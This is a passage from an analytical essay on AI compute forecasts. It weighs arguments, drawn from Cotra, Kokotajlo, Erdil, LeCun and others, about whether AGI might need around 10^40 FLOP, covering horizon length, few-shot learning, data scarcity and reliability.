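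In a comment, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that if Neuromorph worked, researchers should already have made a digital worm. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and the scaled-down procedure would cost about $3. Shah expected that a brain simulation would leave so many details unspecified that searching through them would exhaust the compute. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because evolution can specify each of a worm's few neurons individually. He still put Neuromorph's chance of success above 50%, though he considered it the least promising of the five.

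Other readers doubted that the projects would transform the world even if they worked as described. One asked how a superb game-playing AI would automate much of the economy. Another, who works in aerospace, pointed out that engineers often lack good experimental data, which faster simulation can't replace. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on brain computation underlies Cotra's anchors, put the chance of success with 12 more orders of magnitude of compute at 65%. Kokotajlo accepted that this wasn't crazy.

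Developers have since built a simple form of Amp(GPT-7), in which language models use software tools and hand parts of a task to copies of themselves. They used less than a hundred-millionth of the compute in the thought experiment, which supports Kokotajlo's view that the design is workable. But they also used methods from after 2020, which the thought experiment rules out.

### How far the curves can reach

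Barnett's and Liu's figures near 10^35 FLOP are roughly 12 orders of magnitude above the largest training runs used to fit Hoffmann's formula. A requirement of 10^40 FLOP is more than 17 orders of magnitude above those runs and 13 above the run that trained Grok 4.

An error in the slope has a larger effect the further the trend is extrapolated. Starting from GPT-4's time horizon, the two slopes give estimates that differ by 1.8 orders of magnitude for a task of one working month and by 2.4 for a task of one working year. Even with this much uncertainty, both estimates are well below 10^40. A larger risk is that the relationship changes altogether, and error bars from the fitted data can't measure that risk.

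Suppose a trend has a 90% chance of continuing through each further order of magnitude of compute. Starting from Grok 4's training compute, the trend then has a 71% chance of lasting to 10^30 FLOP but only a 42% chance of lasting to 10^35. If a failure before 10^35 would leave a 20% chance that AGI needs more than 10^40 FLOP, this possibility alone adds about 12% to the probability of such a large requirement. The 90% and 20% are invented, but getting down to Barnett's 0.4% would require much more confidence in the trend than a few years of data can justify.

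Extrapolation is more useful over the next two or three orders of magnitude, where developers can soon test it. If models trained with 10^28 or 10^29 FLOP complete tasks that take people weeks, a requirement near 10^40 will become harder to defend. Supporters of that estimate would have to name an ability that AGI requires but those tasks don't test.

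## Reasons the requirement could still be very large

Learning something new over months, as people do when they enter a profession, is an obvious candidate for such an ability. Cotra had this in mind when she estimated that a network trained with long horizons would need about 10^38 FLOP. Others argue that language models lack something basic to intelligence, that there is too little data to train them, or that they will stay too unreliable.

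Any of these could delay AGI, but a long delay doesn't imply a large compute requirement. An obstacle supports a figure near 10^40 only if that much compute would overcome it and far less would not. If no amount of compute would overcome it, developers need a different method, which might require little compute.

### Training examples as long as the task

According to the horizon-length hypothesis, the compute needed to learn a task rises in proportion to how long feedback takes to arrive, because each training example has to last that long. A model learning to balance a broom gets feedback in under a second, while feedback on a decision about running a company may take months or years, so learning to run a company would take far more compute.

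Cotra's case for long examples starts from how slowly neural networks learn. AlphaStar practised *StarCraft* for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while professional players need a few. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as quickly as a person does, and that researchers were unlikely to write an algorithm for this by hand, so they would have to train a model to be good at learning, which is called meta-learning. Each example is then a whole episode of study, since nobody can tell whether a small change has made the model better at learning chemistry until it has studied some. Evolution probably involved the same delay, because it selected animals for their ability to learn, and each generation lasted months or years.

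Kokotajlo expected short examples to do most of the work. In the dialogue that Habryka published, he imagined a model that trains on 10^14 examples of predicting the next moment. He thought it might then need only 10^8 tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days), or fewer. At one second each, the short examples add up to 10^14 seconds of experience. The long tasks add 10^8 × 10^6 = 10^14 seconds, so they double the cost. Making every example a million seconds long would multiply it by a million. For a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, the totals are:

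| Share of examples lasting a million seconds | Total experience (seconds) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^14 | 10^30 |
| One in a million (Kokotajlo) | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^30 |
| 1% | 10^18 | 10^34 |
| All | 10^20 | 10^36 |

Cotra gave 1% and 10% as examples of what people might expect if they think long tasks will account for most of the compute. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many long examples a model needs, and small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the compute required. One of her simple models assigns a fixed share of the examples to the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder to the next, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% lengthens the average example from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and raises the compute by five orders of magnitude.

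The size of the human genome suggests that the number of long examples could be small. The genome holds only about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, so it cannot contain very much information accumulated over many generations of evolution. One long example per byte would be within a factor of ten of Kokotajlo's figure. Cotra was somewhat sceptical of this argument because, if it were right, researchers should have had more success with meta-learning by 2020.

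Two years later, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave more weight to training on short examples. She had come to think that an AI able to do most AI research would transform the world by speeding up that research. She thought it would not need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, because it could learn from the huge amount of code programmers have written, and a program, unlike a biology paper, shows most of the reasoning behind it. By 2023 she regarded language models trained on short examples, plus some tinkering, as the default route.

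But she had mainly changed the target, and had seen little evidence that training a model to learn efficiently would take less compute than she had thought. Her change of mind is therefore weaker evidence against a very large requirement if the goal is AGI in the strict sense, since an AI that can do virtually any cognitive task must also be able to learn new ones.

Developers have since trained models roughly as Kokotajlo described, with extensive pre-training followed by reinforcement learning on longer problems. Pre-training's share of training compute has fallen since 2024, but pre-trained models now complete some software tasks that take people 16 hours, according to METR's measurements. This is strong evidence against the extreme version of the hypothesis, in which every training example has to last as long as the task.

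Astral Codex Ten instead takes the same measurements to rule out a horizon of seconds, because models can already do tasks of that length without being AGI. This confuses the length of the training examples, which is Cotra's horizon, with the length of the tasks a trained model can do, which METR measures. A model that can do 16-hour tasks after training mostly on short examples is evidence that such training works.

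Astral Codex Ten is more convincing when it argues that AGI is unlikely to need a horizon of years. Most projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do, and many employees of AI companies may not stay that long. If every example in the table lasted a month, the total would be about 3 × 10^36 FLOP. Reaching 10^40 FLOP would require examples lasting about 300 years each, unless the model were much larger or needed many more examples.

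Splitting up a task works best when somebody can check each part. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' 50% time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. A commenter replied that these projects may really be series of shorter tasks, with a true horizon of a few days or a week. The author agreed that this was reasonably likely, but added that an AI with such a horizon could still speed up AI research a lot. Neither figure is much evidence about work that gives no clear feedback for months.

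### Learning from few examples

People often need very little experience to learn something. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of Florida, which required 50 hours of supervised driving before granting a licence, and this was enough to pass the test. A language model can do something similar through in-context learning, where it learns from the text in its context without changing its parameters.

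In 2023, Cotra thought that models were far worse at in-context learning than at other skills. When GPT-3 won praise for translating a sentence into French after seeing a couple of examples, it had learned from them only that the task was translation, because it already knew both languages. GPT-4 was much better and could learn simple new games, but Cotra saw nothing like the flexibility of humans, whose brains evolved for hunting on the savannah and can also build rockets. She expected this weakness to cause trouble wherever a model had to learn something new, and therefore to raise the scale or engineering effort that transformative AI would need.

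Some critics go further and argue that scale can never make up for slow learning. A new employee picks up a firm's unwritten procedures in a few weeks, from perhaps a few dozen cases. If a model needs a thousand times as many, more computers will not help, because the firm doesn't have that many cases, and the procedures would have changed by the time it did. Transformer describes a group of researchers who left leading AI companies because they believe that evolution gave human minds some basic capacity that training on text cannot recreate.

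Cotra's own view was milder. She thought models could make up for slow learning with the enormous background knowledge they get from training, and by writing down lessons in an external memory to consult later. Kokotajlo found the abstract argument plausible but gave it less weight when he thought about concrete work such as programming, which GPT-4 already did well.

Cotra's 2020 report also estimated what it would cost to train a model that learns new video games as quickly as people do. She assumed one-hour examples and a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with about 3 × 10^9 parameters and a speed of 10^11 FLOP/s. Such a model would need about 6 × 10^10 examples:

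3,600 seconds × 10^11 FLOP/s × 6 × 10^10 examples ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it. GPT-4 used about that much compute three years later, but mostly to predict text.

*ARC-AGI-3*, a 2026 benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes close to testing this ability, though with simpler games. It puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

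This is hard to reconcile with the claim that fast learning needs many more orders of magnitude of compute. At the usual growth rate of 4.4x a year, the largest training runs would only have doubled in size between March and September. GPT-6 Astra did far better, scoring 99.9%, with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, so part of the remaining weakness had more to do with handling memory than with training.

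The result is still limited evidence about learning on the job. Once developers knew the format, they could train models on similar games, in which case a high score would partly reflect practice. The games are also much shorter than a month at work. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. But in 2023, according to Habryka's summary, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil all said that much better transfer, such as an AI that trains on one genre of video game and quickly learns another, would make them expect AGI considerably sooner. The new scores are at least a step in that direction.

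If AI systems remain weak at learning on the job, that supports a very large requirement only if a very large training run would fix the weakness. Cotra's long-horizon estimate describes such a run. Some critics instead say that scale cannot help, which gives no reason to expect success at 10^38 or 10^40.

### An ingredient that scaling does not supply

Erdil put even odds on a compute-based model having captured most of what matters. He thought any particular omission he could name was unlikely, but that the model could easily be missing something important. For example, he had mistakenly accepted evolution's total compute as a solid upper bound before noticing that this ignored the chance that evolution had been lucky. The correction turned out to be unimportant, but he could not have known that in advance.

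Erdil expects AGI much later if the compute-based framework is badly wrong, because he sees no other clear path to it. He does not suggest that AGI would then take 10^40 FLOP. His other 50% is doubt about whether compute is the right thing to measure, so adding it to the upper end of a distribution over compute requirements would misrepresent his view.

In *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (April 2022), Jennifer Lin argued that the AI designs of the time might not scale to AGI. She also argued that the total compute used by evolution would not be a safe fallback estimate, because researchers don't know how to define a range of designs that contains a workable one and is still small enough to search.

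One reader restated this as the possibility that the brain has some "special sauce" that an imitation of evolution would miss even with 10^44 FLOP. He thought Lin considered this about 50% likely and Cotra about 10%, while he considered 5% generous. Lin agreed that the dispute depended on such starting probabilities. She added that this number might largely determine the forecast, since anyone who thinks the missing part is large has little reason to be persuaded by Cotra's calculation.

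Lin's argument can lead to a very large requirement, but only if the number of unknown design choices falls within a narrow range. Suppose testing one design takes 10^20 FLOP and researchers have to search blindly. With 10^40 FLOP they could test 10^20 designs, enough to settle about 66 unknown yes-or-no choices. With 56 unknown choices, the search would take about 10^37 FLOP, and with 76, about 10^43. If none of the designs they considered could work, no amount of compute would be enough. Evolution searched less blindly, because partial improvements survived, so the compute needed for a real search should rise less steeply with each added choice. The example still shows that a missing ingredient can easily imply a figure well below 10^40 FLOP, well above it, or no finite figure at all.

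Developers may never search on this scale. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* predicts that people will design the learning algorithm themselves and use automated search, if at all, for a few settings such as the number of layers. On this view, the missing ingredient would come from human research, which takes time and experiments but not necessarily a very large training run.

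Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, expects human-level intelligence to come from a different kind of system than language models. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him calling language models "not a viable path" to it. He has long argued that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a machine needs an internal model of that world to predict what its actions will do. He wants systems to learn this model from sources such as video.

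The progress of language models since 2020 has made LeCun's position harder to defend but has not refuted it, because most of what they have mastered involves text, code or images. Even if he is right, his view does not support a requirement near 10^40 FLOP. It implies that a language model trained with that much compute would also fall short, and it leaves open how much compute his alternative would need. A child learns about the physical world with far less computation than that, so his alternative could also need far less.

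Even if language models cannot reach AGI, it follows that AGI needs 10^40 FLOP only if the sole alternative is a brute-force search like evolution's. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that language models cannot reach AGI at any scale. If they cannot, the forecaster gives a 70% chance that researchers find a method that needs less compute than such a search, a 20% chance that they fall back on a search near 10^40 FLOP, and a 10% chance that they have no workable method. This scenario then contributes 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% to the probability of a requirement near 10^40 FLOP, one-fifth of what the forecaster would get by assigning the whole 40% there.

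If somebody invents a better method in 2035, the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms would be unchanged, but we could no longer use it to predict when AGI will arrive.

### Running out of data

Language models need more text as they grow, and the supply of human-written text is limited. In a comment on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader cited an estimate of about 3.2 trillion tokens of publicly available text and compared it with the 22 trillion data points for the median transformative model in Cotra's report. Developers have already passed 3.2 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute implies about 15 trillion, at six FLOP per parameter per token.

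There is a real limit somewhere, and Hoffmann's scaling law shows what would happen there. With a fixed amount of data, extra compute can only go into a larger model, and the part of the loss that depends on data stays where it is. Suppose that developers could never get more than 10^14 tokens, about six times what Llama used. With the values that Hoffmann's team fitted, the data part is then 0.0494, and the compute needed to reach a given gap between the loss and the unpredictability of human text is:

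| Gap to reach | With unlimited data (FLOP) | With 10^14 tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 5 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^28 |
| 0.050 | 2 × 10^28 | 8 × 10^31 |
| 0.049 | 2 × 10^28 | Impossible |

A shortage of data can therefore raise the requirement by several orders of magnitude. But a slightly worse shortage would put AGI out of reach with any amount of compute. For the requirement to be near 10^40 FLOP, the gap that AGI needs would have to be within about a millionth of the limit, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If data runs out, scaling will probably stop working, and developers will have to find other data or methods that need less.

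AI developers can train on audio and video, use the same text more than once, or train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Another commenter on Cotra's update argued that people learn from much higher-quality data and outperform language models after the equivalent of only a few billion tokens. That is a reason to think current models are missing something, but it also shows that human-level ability does not require a vast amount of text.

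### Reliability

A system that usually works may be useless for a job where mistakes have serious consequences. In 2023, Cotra gave the example of self-driving cars. Five to ten years earlier, vision systems had seemed good enough for driving except in rare or deliberately confusing situations. Handling those situations took considerably larger models and much more work on the cars. She thought language models had a similar weakness, and that it was unclear how quickly they were improving in this respect.

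This could lead directly to a requirement near 10^40 FLOP. By Hoffmann's law, the gap in loss shrinks very slowly, in inverse proportion to compute raised to the power 0.154. If the rate of serious mistakes fell equally slowly, reducing it to a tenth would take about three million times as much compute. Reducing it to a hundredth would take about 10^13 times as much, or about 5 × 10^39 FLOP if we start from Grok 4's level.

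Mistakes on real tasks have become rarer much faster than loss has fallen. If a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, the rise in METR's 50% time horizon from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 means that the failure rate per minute fell by a factor of about 60. The power law would have predicted a reduction of at most about 30% from the extra training compute alone. Better methods probably explain most of the difference, so the slow decline in loss is a poor guide to the compute that reliability will require.

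A system can also become more reliable by catching and correcting its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. Kokotajlo expected groups of AI agents to succeed this way. If a system corrects nine out of ten mistakes, only a tenth remain, though it needs extra computation while it runs. Cotra agreed in principle but doubted that four years would be enough to make it work. Kokotajlo accepted that he had underestimated the practical difficulties, but he thought they would add a few years to a forecast rather than double the training requirement on a logarithmic scale.

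Recovery works less well against an opponent who looks for weaknesses. A model that fails once in a million ordinary cases may fail every time once someone finds an input that causes the failure, so its average failure rate is a poor measure of this danger. Nobody has shown how much compute it would take to remove the danger, or whether a solution depends on compute.

For ordinary work, we can roughly estimate how much training compute reliability would require. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that time horizons keep doubling every 170 days, and finds that models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years. If training runs also kept growing by 4.4x a year from Grok 4's level, they would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by then. Raising the success rate from 80% to 99% would take a failure rate about 22 times lower, or about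 two more years on the same trend, bringing the estimate to 4 × 10^30 FLOP. The author has little confidence in extrapolating even four years ahead and expects growth in compute to slow. But the estimate would have to be too low by more than nine orders of magnitude for reliability alone to require 10^40 FLOP.
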